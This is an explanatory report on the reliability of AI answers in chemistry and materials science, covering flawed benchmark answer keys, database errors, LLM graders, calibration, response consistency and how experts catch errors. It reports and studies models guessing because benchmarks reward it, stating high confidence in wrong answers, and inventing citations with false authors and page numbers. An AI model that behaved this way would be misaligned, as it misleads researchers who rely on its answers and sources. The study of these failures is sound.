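The chemistry part of Humanity's Last Exam has similar flaws. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, found that published research contradicted about 29% of the reference answers in chemistry and biology. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify the answers fully. Scale AI, which helped create the exam, later did its own check and estimated an error rate of 18%.

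Among the chemistry questions that failed the first check by Zhai and colleagues, 67% had a valid official answer, but 70% had an invalid official worked solution. A grader who used those solutions to judge a model's explanation would often penalise correct statements.

One of the physics corrections concerned a semiconductor. The question was about excitons, which are electrons bound to the positively charged holes they leave behind. The original solution confused the band gap, the position of a peak in the spectrum and the binding energy, and arrived at a negative value for an energy that has to be positive. The corrected values fit the formula for a two-dimensional crystal,

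E(n) = Ry/(n − ½)²

where Ry is the exciton's Rydberg energy, which sets the scale, and n numbers the levels. The lowest level has a binding energy of 2 eV, so Ry is 0.5 eV and the third level has a binding energy of 0.08 eV. Here the reference answer contained the sign error, and a model that got the sign right would have lost the mark.

Other tests are much more reliable. *ChemExplain* (2026), a benchmark of explanations in chemistry, had eight chemists answer 600 questions without seeing the source papers. GPT-5.4 made 140 errors, 125 of them on questions that at least five of the chemists had answered correctly. About 89% of the errors therefore look like the model's own.

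In *LabOPBench* (2026), which tests laboratory decisions, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 300 answers about organic synthesis, and 266 missed full marks. Two experts read all 266 and attached an error label to 159. The other 107 may have lost marks because they left something out or because the scoring was strict, so their lost marks are weak evidence of false statements.

The most relevant check for materials compared model answers with databases. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, asked Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B for properties of named compounds. Their first comparison flagged 116 band gaps as wrong, but 107 of these were correct measured values. The database contained calculated band gaps, and the method behind them gives values 1 to 2 eV too low. When the researchers accepted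 either kind of value, the error rate fell from 34.6% to zero. (This rule is lenient, since it gives a wrong answer two values to match by luck.)

The same rule lowered the error rate for formation energy only slightly, from 33.7% to 31.3%. Calculated and measured formation energies nearly agree, so the errors here were the models' own. The error rate for space groups stayed at 5.8%, although only 54% of the models' answers gave a readable space group. Across all the properties, Qwen3-235B made 131 of the 248 genuine errors and GPT-5.5 made 18.

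A separate test on physical constants produced about 29 apparent errors, and about 23 of those came from the software that read the answers. The software dropped the exponent from numbers in scientific notation, so it read a correct value for the electron's charge as about 1.6 instead of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹.

### The two materials exams

The MaScQA exam questions seem to contain few obvious flaws. Bajan and Lambard removed six of the 650 before testing newer models. Two lacked an image and one was a duplicate. Another had no valid answer. It asked which of four items is not part of a casting mould's gating system (the channels for the molten metal).

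The last two questions concerned a stretched elastomer whose stress falls from 10 to 5 MPa in 40 days. The official key awarded marks to everyone instead of giving a number, so there was nothing to grade against. But both can be answered if the stress is assumed to decay exponentially, which gives a relaxation time of 40/ln 2, or 58 days, and a stress of 3.5 MPa after 60 days.

Six questions are less than 1% of the exam, too few to explain why the best models of 2024 got 16% wrong. But most of these flaws are easy to notice while preparing the data, so the list is weak evidence of how many other answers in the key are false. One of the ten wrong answers that Miret and Krishnan printed, about X-ray reflections of iron, had a flawed reference answer.

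In MSQA, language models wrote the reference answers from research papers. Cheung and colleagues had two materials science PhD students check a random sample for factual accuracy, relevance and logical coherence, and 92.86% of the answers met all three criteria. The paper gives the sample size as 50, but no whole number of answers out of 50 equals 92.86%. The figure fits 39 out of 42, or 78 out of 84 separate judgments. If 3 of 42 answers failed, the true failure rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 20%.

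In the sample, 7% of reference answers failed at least one criterion. At that rate, about 105 of the 1,471 questions behind Grok-3's long-answer score would have a flawed reference answer. GPT-4o marked 223 of Grok-3's answers incorrect. Flawed references could account for nearly half of those marks, but only if every one of them led GPT-4o to mark a correct answer incorrect, which is unlikely.

### When a materials database is wrong

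A grader that relies on a database inherits the database's mistakes, including atoms assigned to the wrong site. In *Score-based diffusion models for accurate crystal-structure inpainting and reconstruction of hydrogen positions*, Reents, Cantarella and colleagues (2026) removed the hydrogen atoms from known crystals and had a generative model put them back. For the perovskite BaLiH₃, the model placed the hydrogen on Wyckoff position 3c, while the database entry had it on 3d.

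The original experimental paper supports the model. It gives a lithium-hydrogen distance of 2.01 Å and a barium-hydrogen distance of 2.84 Å. The database entry has the two distances swapped, which is the same mistake as in the constructed answer about strontium titanate. The swap seems to have happened when someone copied the structure into the database. A model that described BaLiH₃ correctly would fail a test based on this entry.

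The entry for YMn₂H₆ has a similar problem. It attaches the hydrogen to yttrium, but the original paper describes groups of six hydrogens around manganese. Hydrogen positions are especially prone to such errors because hydrogen scatters X-rays very weakly. In SrAlH₃, the experimenters had trouble locating it. The generative model's arrangement has a much lower calculated energy than theirs and would produce almost the same X-ray pattern, so the X-ray data can't show which is right.

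Measured properties can also mislead. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) reports 13 records with implausibly high efficiencies in a database of perovskite solar cells. At least seven came from papers on cells for indoor light, where efficiency figures are not comparable with those for sunlight. Six of the benchmark's 755 reference answers depended on these 13 records.

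### Wrong answers marked right

All of these corrections raise scores because they start from answers marked wrong. Some wrong answers are also marked right, but the Yale reviewers never looked at the 252 questions with accepted answers, and they published no count of such mistakes for CMT-Benchmark or CritPt.

Graders accepted at least 42 answers to CMT-Benchmark questions that the specialists later found defective. The model scored 61.0% on 50 questions with four attempts each, which is 122 accepted answers, and at most 80 of those could have come from the 20 sound questions. Some flaws, such as an unstated but obvious assumption, would not have affected the answer. In other cases, graders may have accepted an answer because it matched a false reference.

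Han and colleagues measured both kinds of grading mistake. They calculated the correct answers by computer from 45,441 solar-cell records. Several systems built on Qwen3-14B then wrote 4,530 answers, 20.4% of which were correct, and three language models graded those answers.

| Judge | What it received besides the question and answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
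| Claude Opus 5.5 | reference answer | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | retrieved material | 8.9% | 33.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | nothing | 11.1% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | reference answer | 10.3% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | nothing | 45.7% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | reference answer | 17.0% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | nothing | 58.0% | 22.4% |

When given a reference answer, Opus 5.5 made almost no grading mistakes. Qwen3-14B made many, and on balance they made the systems it graded look more accurate than they were. It accepted about 370 wrong answers and rejected about 150 right ones, because far more of the answers were wrong than right.

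The total score can look right despite such mistakes. With retrieved material but no reference answer, Opus 5.5 put overall accuracy at 20.8%, close to the true 20.4%, although it had rejected a third of the right answers. It had the most trouble with answers that came from a database query, accepting 46.6% of the wrong ones without a reference answer, compared with 0.8% when it had one.

MSQA's long-answer scores also depend on a model judge, which is given a reference answer. GPT-4o's marks matched human experts' in 77% of cases. When Cheung and colleagues used the cheaper GPT-4o-mini as the judge instead, Qwen-2.5-7B's score rose from 51% to 95%. GPT-4o-mini favoured long answers and accepted vague ones. It also accepted the false claim that Li₄SnS₄ is an anode material, which GPT-4o had rejected.

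## Why does a wrong answer sound as sure as a right one?

People use "confidence" for three different features of a model's answers. Tone is how sure the wording sounds, so "the lattice contracts" has a more confident tone than "the lattice probably contracts". A stated probability is the number a model gives when a user asks how sure it is. Repetition is when the model gives the same answer each time a user repeats a question, for example ten times out of ten.

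An answer can have a confident tone, a high stated probability, or consistency across repeated runs without having the other two. A model might write "the lattice contracts" without hedging, state 60% confidence when asked, and write "expands" on the next run. Tone alone determines whether an error counts as confident, but researchers more often measure stated probability or repetition because both produce numbers.

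### Calibration

Calibration is the match between how sure a model says it is and how often it is right. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the formal condition for a perfect match as

Pr(Z = 1 | C) = C

where C is the stated confidence and Z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Of all the answers given with 70% confidence, for example, 70% should be right.

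Suppose a model answers 20 questions about whether a dopant expands a lattice (the numbers are made up).

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 20 points |
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 60% | none |

The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers. Here it is 10 points, or 0.10. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each answer's stated confidence and its outcome. A right answer at 90% contributes 0.1² = 0.01, and a wrong one contributes 0.9² = 0.81. The average over all 20 answers is 0.245. Lower is better on both measures.

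If the model had given 65% confidence for every answer, its confidence would have matched its overall accuracy of 13 out of 20, and its calibration error would have been zero. But this would not have helped anyone decide which answers to look up, because the confidence would have been the same for right and wrong answers. To be useful, confidence also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

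### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because the usual tests reward it. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a probability p of being right therefore expects p points from answering and none from abstaining, so answering scores better on average however small p is. If two models have learned the same facts, but one answers "I don't know" when it is unsure and the other always guesses, the one that guesses will score higher. Developers who want high scores will therefore tend to produce models that guess.

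Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including Humanity's Last Exam, gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades chats on a ten-point scale, but its instructions suggest that admitting ignorance may score lower than a fair answer with some false statements. They list India's GATE, the source of the MaScQA questions, among exams that deduct or once deducted marks for wrong answers. But a wrong answer and a blank count the same in the accuracy figures for models on MaScQA.

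Models have many occasions to guess. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate after the first stage of training should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a model at that stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Many lattice parameters probably appear in only one or two papers, but they can be partly predicted from properties such as ion size, so the bound doesn't apply to them directly.

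Kalai and colleagues propose printing a penalty in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. Answering then pays only if the probability of being right is above t. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right about chromium in corundum. With t = 0.5 the penalty is 1, and the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2, so the model should answer. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 3, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and the model should abstain. (The paper gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

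There is some evidence that later training damages calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint two 2023 OpenAI charts comparing GPT-4's accuracy on multiple-choice questions with the probabilities it assigned to the options. The probabilities matched its accuracy well before reinforcement learning (training that rewards preferred outputs) and less well afterwards. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) also reports that reinforcement learning with all-or-nothing rewards worsens calibration.

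### Objections to the grading account

Grading helps explain why a model answers at all, but it explains the answer's confident tone less well. A grader who checks only whether the lattice expands or contracts will give "the lattice probably expands" and "the lattice expands" the same mark, so a model loses nothing by keeping "probably". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) attributes the confident tone to training on human feedback, which rewards confident responses whether or not they are correct. The training text probably contributes too, since papers and textbooks seldom hedge when they describe a well-known crystal.

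Penalties also work only if the model's probabilities are low when its answers are likely to be wrong. A model that assigns 95% probability to the wrong answer "contracts" would still give it with t set at 0.9. This may be why models kept giving the same wrong answer in the policy experiment.

Training a model to abstain also has a drawback. According to *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, a model trained to write "I don't know" may withhold facts it has, though training only on correct answers teaches it to guess. Refusing every question about dopants would prevent direction errors but make a chatbot useless for those questions.

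Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under the new scoring to see whether it guessed less, so their case rests on the argument about incentives and the survey of benchmarks. They acknowledge that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" ignores how serious an error is and the many ways a model can hedge. They add that a search tool does not remove the incentive, because guessing still scores better than "I don't know" whenever the search finds nothing useful.

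### Stated confidence

Chemists measured the problem early with ChemBench, a set of more than 2,700 chemistry questions that Kevin Jablonka's team at the University of Jena published in *Nature Chemistry* in 2025. The team compared models such as GPT-4 with 19 experienced chemists and asked the models to rate their own reliability. Körner reports in *Artificial intelligence in modern chemistry* that the chemists sometimes admitted they could not answer with certainty, while the best models often gave wrong answers with great confidence. The contrast was especially clear for nuclear magnetic resonance spectra. These spectra depend on the surroundings of each atom in a molecule, and a site error in a crystal is also a mistake about an atom's surroundings.

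Those models are now old, and some newer ones are much better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models three times on 200 multiple-choice questions and required a probability with each answer. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact calculation, particular words in well-known books, and facts that nobody could work out, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367.

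Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the score someone would get by guessing among the four options and always reporting 25% confidence. These scores don't prove poor calibration, because the Brier score also depends on accuracy. The imaginary model that always gave 65% was perfectly calibrated, but its score would be 0.2275. However, a perfectly calibrated model's expected score is at most 0.25, so Flash-Lite's 0.367 shows that its stated confidence was far from its accuracy.

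These results also complicate the grading account. Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories, although its developer presumably cares about the same all-or-nothing benchmarks as other developers do. Reasoning seems to help, since GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at its lowest effort setting to 0.117 at the standard one. Refusals were a poor sign of doubt. Anthropic's models and the Gemini 3 models almost never refused. Refusals were most common on the book questions, but most of those were about copyright.

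Answers that models give with high confidence are much more likely to be right on easy questions than on hard ones. In *Alvorada-Bench* (2025), which used Brazilian university entrance exams, more than 90% of high-confidence answers were right. In *VIALS* (2026), models interpreted images from the life sciences and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Seven models used the lower ratings often enough to allow a comparison. Their answers rated 4 or 5 were about 6 to 20 percentage points more accurate than their other answers, but were still right at most 30% of the time.

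The gap between models and people in knowing which answers to trust is widest when they predict the results of experiments. In *SciPredict AI Research Scientist*, models were right about 20% of the time even when they reported very high confidence. Human experts were also right about 20% of the time overall, but their accuracy rose from about 5% on questions they judged impossible to answer without doing the experiment to about 80% on those they judged feasible.

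Stated confidence seems to fall more slowly than accuracy as questions get harder. "Very sure" may deserve some trust in an answer about the structure of table salt, which is close to an exam question. It may deserve less in an answer about a rare dopant in an obscure oxide, which is closer to predicting an experiment.

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found that when models answered scientific questions at length, as chatbots usually do when explaining something, they mostly chose from a few high confidence scores. In models trained to follow instructions, these scores had no correlation with accuracy. Reasoning models did slightly better, most notably OpenAI's gpt-oss family on difficult questions.

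A model's stated confidence can also depend more on the model than on the question. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on matching answers to the ages of the people who wrote them. Average stated confidence ranged from about 62 to 88 out of 100 across models, and it predicted which model had answered far better than whether the answer was right. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o reported higher confidence when they were wrong than when they were right. DeepSeek V4's confidence stayed so close to 88 that it gave almost no information about individual answers. The task has nothing to do with science, but a user who asks two chatbots about a crystal and believes the one with the higher percentage could easily be choosing the model that usually reports higher numbers, whether or not its answer is right.

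Models are also more confident in an answer when it appears as their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that, for one group of wrong answers, models' confidence was near zero when the answer appeared as the user's but as high as 60% when it appeared as the model's.

For chemistry and materials, Polat and colleagues measured an expected calibration error of 0.139 across claims by Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B. Asking the models to state their confidence within the answer instead of afterwards made them more confident but no better calibrated.

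### Response entropy

Repetition has its own measure. Response entropy shows how much a model's answers vary when the same question is asked repeatedly:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of runs that gave answer i. If every run gives the same answer, H is zero. The table shows three made-up sets of ten answers about the band gap of gallium arsenide, which is about 1.42 electronvolts (eV) at room temperature. The logarithms are natural ones.

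| Ten answers | H |
|---|---|
| 1.9 eV ten times | 0 |
| 1.4 eV four times, 1.5 eV three times, 1.9 eV twice, 0.9 eV once | 1.28 |
| Ten different values | 2.30 |

In the first row, the only share is 1, and log 1 = 0, so H = 0. In the second, H = −(0.4 log 0.4 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 1.28. In the third, each share is 0.1, so H = log 10 = 2.30.

The answers in the first row have the lowest entropy but are all wrong, while the most common answer in the second row is right to one decimal place. The formula also doesn't measure how far apart the answers are, so changing the stray 0.9 eV to 9 eV would leave H at 1.28.

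### Ten runs each for 25 models

*Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, by Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026), is the largest study in materials science of how models respond to repeated questions. They gave 25 models, from Gemma-2B to GPT-4.1, four tasks and asked each question ten times.

Two tasks required answers in words. In one, the model had to choose which of seven crystal systems a compound belongs to, given only its chemical formula. In the other, it had to complete facts, such as a key property of barium titanate, from MatKG, a database of relations extracted from the materials literature. The other two tasks required numbers. Given only the formula, the model had to predict a compound's band gap in one and its dielectric constant, a measure of how strongly it polarises in an electric field, in the other. The researchers tested each model as released and after fine-tuning,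 which is further training on examples of the task.

| | Before fine-tuning | Best result after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Crystal system, right | 13–39% | 66% (GPT-4.1-mini) |
| MatKG, first answer right | 2–6% | 68% (GPT-4.1-mini) |
| Band gap, typical error | 1.3 eV (GPT-4.1) to 2.2 eV (Llama-2-13B) | 0.70 eV (Llama-3-70B) |
| Dielectric constant, typical error | 5.4 to 29 | 1.8 (GPT-4o) |

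The typical error is the root mean square error, which gives large mistakes extra weight. Picking one of the seven crystal systems at random would be right 14% of the time, so the weakest models' answers were almost useless. A formula doesn't always determine the crystal system. Barium titanate, for example, is tetragonal at room temperature and cubic above its Curie temperature.

Before fine-tuning, the models gave varying answers on the word tasks and repeated themselves on the number tasks. A user who asked several times for a crystal system would often have seen the answers disagree, but one who asked for a band gap would have seen much the same precise-looking number each time, often far from the reference value. Venugopal and colleagues call this "confident hallucination", though "confident" here refers only to repetition, since they did not ask the models how sure they were. They also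 note that response entropy, which measures whether a model settles on one answer, is different from calibration.

Some of the repeated band gaps may have been right, because the reference values are calculations from the Materials Project, where Polat and colleagues found band gaps 1 to 2 eV below measured values. If so, fine-tuning on calculated values would improve the score partly by teaching the model to give calculated values instead of measured ones. This can't explain everything, because many of the 38,644 compounds probably have no familiar measured value, and the dielectric constants had large errors too.

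Venugopal and colleagues also used a sampling temperature of 0.1, which made the model more likely to repeat an answer across runs. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At a temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At 0.1 the exponent is 10. If a model gives one token 60% and another 40%, the ratio between them becomes 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the first token's probability rises to 98%. Ten runs would then all choose the same token 84% of the time, compared with less than 1% at a temperature of 1.

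Agreement at this temperature is therefore weak evidence that the model strongly preferred one number. Scatter is better evidence of ignorance, because two answers have to be almost equally likely at this temperature for both to appear often. But some of the scatter on the MatKG task may only be different wordings of the same answer. The two kinds of task are also hard to compare, because the methods section gives a single entropy formula, while the results section describes the entropy for numbers as coming from the variance across runs.

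Later results from Polat and colleagues do not show the same divide. Over eight samples, the average agreement on molecular formulas for rare compounds was only 0.21, although the researchers had expected models to repeat a single wrong formula. Numerical answers for formation energy also varied between samples, whether or not the model's main answer was right. Whether a wrong number repeats seems to depend on the model, the property and the settings.

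### What fine-tuning changes

On the word tasks, fine-tuning made models more accurate and more consistent. Entropy fell by 25% to 99%, which Venugopal and colleagues interpret as convergence on correct answers. Their most extreme case suggests that a model can also converge on wrong ones. Zephyr-7B's entropy on MatKG fell by 99%, but only 57% of its first answers were right. Its wrong answers now barely varied when a question was repeated, so users could no longer rely on disagreement between answers as a warning.

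On the numerical tasks, accuracy improved, but entropy rose in some cases and fell in others. Zephyr-7B's entropy on band gaps fell by 92%. GPT-4o's entropy on band gaps roughly doubled, and Llama-3-70B's on dielectric constants rose by 480%, so a model can become more accurate while its answers become less consistent.

Fine-tuning models on band gaps also didn't help them identify crystal systems. They got only 13% to 35% right, about the same as before fine-tuning. On MatKG, a fine-tuned model did better when the correct answer had often been an answer in its training examples, but how often the material in the question had appeared made no difference. Venugopal and colleagues conclude that such a model learns which words belong together but doesn't represent why a material is piezoelectric.

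### Information that doesn't reach the answer

A model's written answer can be less accurate than the information inside the model. Venugopal and colleagues trained small, separate programs, called probes, to predict a property of a material from the numbers that three fine-tuned models (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B) computed at each layer after reading its formula. For band gaps, probes on the middle layers were at least as accurate as the model's written answer. Converting the internal numbers into written digits evidently adds no accuracy for this property and may lose some.

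For dielectric constants, the probes' errors were about three times as large as those of the written answers. The difference mostly came from compounds with unusually high values, and it nearly disappeared for typical ones. The researchers suspected that the much smaller dielectric dataset was the cause, but when they cut the band-gap data to the same size, the probes still did well on band gaps. Because a probe learns from correct answers, its success shows that the information can be extracted, but not that the model could have used it to flag its own mistake.

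The probabilities a model assigns to its digits are another internal signal. Ozawa, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) recorded them for two Llama models, with one billion and eight billion parameters, that predicted formation energies and band gaps (*Scale-Dependent Input Representation and Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Materials Property Prediction*). They averaged −log p, where p is the probability of each token, over the tokens before the decimal fraction. An average of 0.2, for example, corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.2), or 82%.

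Before fine-tuning, this measure had no clear relation to the size of the error, and the models often gave high probabilities to badly wrong numbers. After fine-tuning on about 125,000 crystals, higher probabilities went with smaller errors in both models. Discarding the least certain predictions lowered the average error, but the researchers explored cut-offs on the test data rather than fixing one in advance. When the measure included the digits after the decimal point, the predictions with the highest probabilities were no longer the most accurate.

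This result qualifies Venugopal and colleagues' conclusion that consistency is a weak guide for numbers even after fine-tuning. Ten runs at a low temperature give only a rough estimate of the probabilities that Ozawa and colleagues read directly. An ordinary chatbot user sees only the number, with the same decimal places whether its probability was 30% or 99%.

### Changing the question, the examples or the date

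Agreement over ten runs of one prompt also doesn't show whether a model would give the same answer if the prompt changed. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the performance and robustness of LLMs in materials science Q&A*, tested this with 113 multiple-choice questions from a first-year course at the University of Toronto. They altered the questions in five ways and gave them to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

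| Change to the question | Effect |
|---|---|
| Mixed and converted units | Lower accuracy in all three models |
| Sentences in a different order | Little effect on easy questions, more on harder ones |
| Synonyms for technical terms | Slight drop in the GPT models, slight gain in DeepSeek-R1 |
| Irrelevant text from outside materials science | Slight drop in GPT-3.5 on easy questions, generally none in the others |
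| Unneeded materials data with numbers | Largest drop in GPT-3.5, small to moderate drops in the others on hard questions |

The effect of units is the most relevant to lattice questions, because 0.1 nanometres and 1 ångström are the same length and a correct answer should not depend on which one appears. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model of the three, was the most stable, with accuracy often above 90%. All three models are now old. The experiment shows that an answer can depend on wording that should not matter, but not how often this happens with current models. (Rewording a question can also serve as a check on its answer.)

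Wang and colleagues found another form of repetition when they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to predict the yield strength of steels, the stress at which they start to deform permanently. Each prompt contained 25 other steels with known strengths. When those steels were similar in composition to the target steel, the predictions varied sensibly and the average error was about 80 megapascals. When they were very different, the model kept returning the same few strengths for different steels. Similarly, Ozawa and colleagues' smallest model gave values near 0 eV for most of the crystals described to it before fine-tuning.

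Giving the same answer for many different materials suggests that a model does not know the right ones, and Wang and colleagues propose treating this repetition as a warning. But someone who asked about only one steel, even ten times, would keep getting the same answer and could not tell that it was the model's default.

A specialised model can also be wrong without any sign of it in the output. LLM-Prop predicts band gaps from written descriptions of crystals and gives each prediction as a plain number. Its average error barely changed when irrelevant text was added to the descriptions (0.287 eV, compared with 0.286 eV), but adding a sentence from another material's description raised the error by 39%, to 0.398 eV.

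Answers can also change when the prompt stays the same. Venugopal and colleagues asked OpenAI models identical band-gap questions over the 18 months to December 2025. The typical error differed from its average by up to 9% for GPT-4, 13% for a fine-tuned GPT model, 19% for GPT-3.5 and 43% for GPT-4o. They trace GPT-4o's jump to a change in the version behind OpenAI's service on 20 November 2024, so a consistency check made the day before would not have covered the new version. They recommend recording the exact model version and the date, or using a downloaded model whose parameters cannot change.

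## How do specialists find the errors, and what do they miss?

A specialist can check an answer by splitting it into claims and testing each one against physics from outside the answer. Studies of experts at work suggest they readily notice misinterpreted science but often don't check the references.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

The paragraph below is a constructed example with one false claim. It concerns zirconia (ZrO₂), a ceramic that conducts oxygen ions when hot and serves as the electrolyte in many fuel cells. The percentages are by moles.

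> Zirconia with 8% yttria (Y₂O₃) is a cubic crystal in which eight oxygen sites surround each metal ion. Yttrium ions replace some of the zirconium ions and expand the lattice because they are larger. Every two yttrium ions leave one oxygen site empty. Oxygen ions move through the crystal by hopping into the empty sites, so raising the yttria content to 12% makes the material conduct better.

A specialist would first separate the claims, because one sentence can contain both a true claim and a false one. The last sentence, for example, contains a mechanism and a conclusion drawn from it.

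| Claim | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The crystal is cubic at 8% yttria | Look-up, since pure zirconia is not cubic at room temperature | True |
| Eight oxygen sites surround each metal ion | Bond length and number of atoms | True |
| Yttrium expands the lattice | Ion sizes (1.02 Å against 0.84 Å), then measured cell edges, since missing oxygen could shrink the lattice | True |
| Two yttrium ions leave one oxygen site empty | Charge: two Y³⁺ ions have two fewer positive charges than two Zr⁴⁺ ions, and one missing O²⁻ ion balances that | True |
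| Oxygen ions hop into empty sites | Look-up | True |
| 12% yttria conducts better than 8% | Two opposing mechanisms, then measured conductivities | False |

A specialist can check the oxygen sites from the cell edge *a*, about 5.14 Å. If metal ions sit at the corners and face centres of the cell and oxygen sits at (¼, ¼, ¼) and the equivalent points, each metal ion has eight oxygen sites at a distance of √3*a*/4, or 2.23 Å. Standard ionic radii for zirconium and oxygen add up to 2.22 Å, so the description fits.

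Suppose the answer had put oxygen at the cell's centre and edge midpoints instead. Each metal ion would then have six oxygens at *a*/2, or 2.57 Å, which is a third of an ångström too far. The formula also rules this out, because a cell with four metal ions needs eight oxygens and there are only four such positions.

The claim about conductivity is a direction error. Adding yttria creates more empty sites for oxygen to hop into. But an empty site acts like a positive charge in the crystal and a yttrium ion acts like a negative one, so they attract each other, and this attraction holds back more of the empty sites as yttria is added. Reasoning alone can't settle which effect is stronger, but measurements at fuel-cell temperatures show that conductivity peaks near 8% yttria and then falls.

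A reader who checked the claim only against the mechanism in the paragraph would have accepted it. Before accepting any claim about the direction of an effect, it is safer to look for a mechanism that would have the opposite effect, and to look up a measurement if there is one.

### Ten scientists and answers about their own papers

Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues studied what scientists notice when they check answers about their own papers (*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering*, 2026). A system generated the answers by passing up to 60 relevant sentences from the papers to Mixtral-8x7B, an open model small enough to run on a laboratory's own computers.

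Two specialists on the research team, one in aircraft noise and one in non-destructive testing, wrote 68 questions about nine of their papers and commented on the answers. They then labelled the errors described in their own comments, and a language-model developer labelled all 68. Of the 49 different labels they produced, the specialists and the developer had only 20 in common. In one case, the developer thought an answer about testing a microphone array lacked detail, while the specialist also saw a mistake about the order of the tests.

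The team merged the labels into 20 error patterns in seven categories: incorrect answers, hallucinations, incomplete answers, misread questions, failures to combine sources, formatting problems and system failures. It defined a hallucination as plausible information that is factually incorrect or completely made up.

Ten other scientists, with 10 to 45 years of research experience, then each chose three of their own papers and wrote twelve questions. They thought aloud as they read the answers for the first time and pointed out any faults. Afterwards they went through a checklist of 34 questions based on the error patterns. The table shows how many of the ten found some of the errors at each stage.

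| Error | Unaided | With the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation of the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Right general idea, wrong details | 8 | 2 |
| Main point missing | 8 | 1 |
| Too wordy | 8 | 0 |
| Self-contradiction | 5 | 0 |
| Invented page, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| False citation details | 1 | 8 |

The checklist column seems to count only new finds, since it shows 0 for misinterpretation, which all ten had already noticed.

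The scientists checked numbers, equations and tables closely against their papers, and some wrote trick questions to test the system. But only one set out to check the citations, which contained false authors, journals and page numbers. Another happened to notice a false citation because the scientist's own name was wrong in it. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the scientists didn't know how often models invent citations, and that checking them takes too long for a two-hour session.

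The size of the checklist's effect is uncertain. The paper's table reports that eight scientists found false citations with it, but the text names only five. Everyone used the checklist on a second reading, and no comparison group reread the answers without it, so extra time may explain some of the finds. Still, rereading alone would probably have turned up more errors of every kind, whereas eight scientists newly found false citation details and no more than four newly found any other type of error.

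The study also has no complete list of the errors in the answers, so the share the scientists caught is unknown. Authors checking answers about their own papers have an unusual advantage. When one scientist asked what a diffractive optic is, the answer listed reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion but left out diffraction, the principle the device is named after. An optics specialist would notice the omission at once, but a chemist might not.

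Mixtral-8x7B is much weaker than current models, and the system couldn't read figures, so the study is weak evidence of how often models make these errors now. Its finding about citations is about people, and it matters for the last step of the checking procedure. Someone checking a model's value for the conductivity of zirconia has to open the paper the model cites, because a correct-looking citation is no evidence that the paper exists or supports the claim.

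### Twelve experts on cuprate superconductors

Cuprates are copper-oxide materials, some of which conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures, and physicists still disagree about why. For *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models*, Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues (2025) asked 12 specialists to write 67 questions about cuprates, on topics ranging from single numerical values to disputed theories.

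The team also collected 3,279 papers, mostly from the reference lists of 15 review articles, and kept the 1,726 that reported experiments. Google's NotebookLM and a system built for the study answered from those papers. Four other systems, ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Perplexity, Claude 3.5 and Gemini Advanced 1.5 Pro, could search the web. The team collected the answers in December 2024.

Nine specialists graded the text without knowing which system had written it. They gave 2 for good, 1 for acceptable and 0 for bad on four criteria: balance between rival views, completeness, brevity and supporting evidence. NotebookLM had the highest average for balance, completeness and evidence. For each of the other systems, the table gives a p-value, which is the probability of a gap from NotebookLM at least as large as the one observed if the two systems were equally good. A smaller p-value usually means a wider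 gap.

| Compared with NotebookLM | Balance | Completeness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
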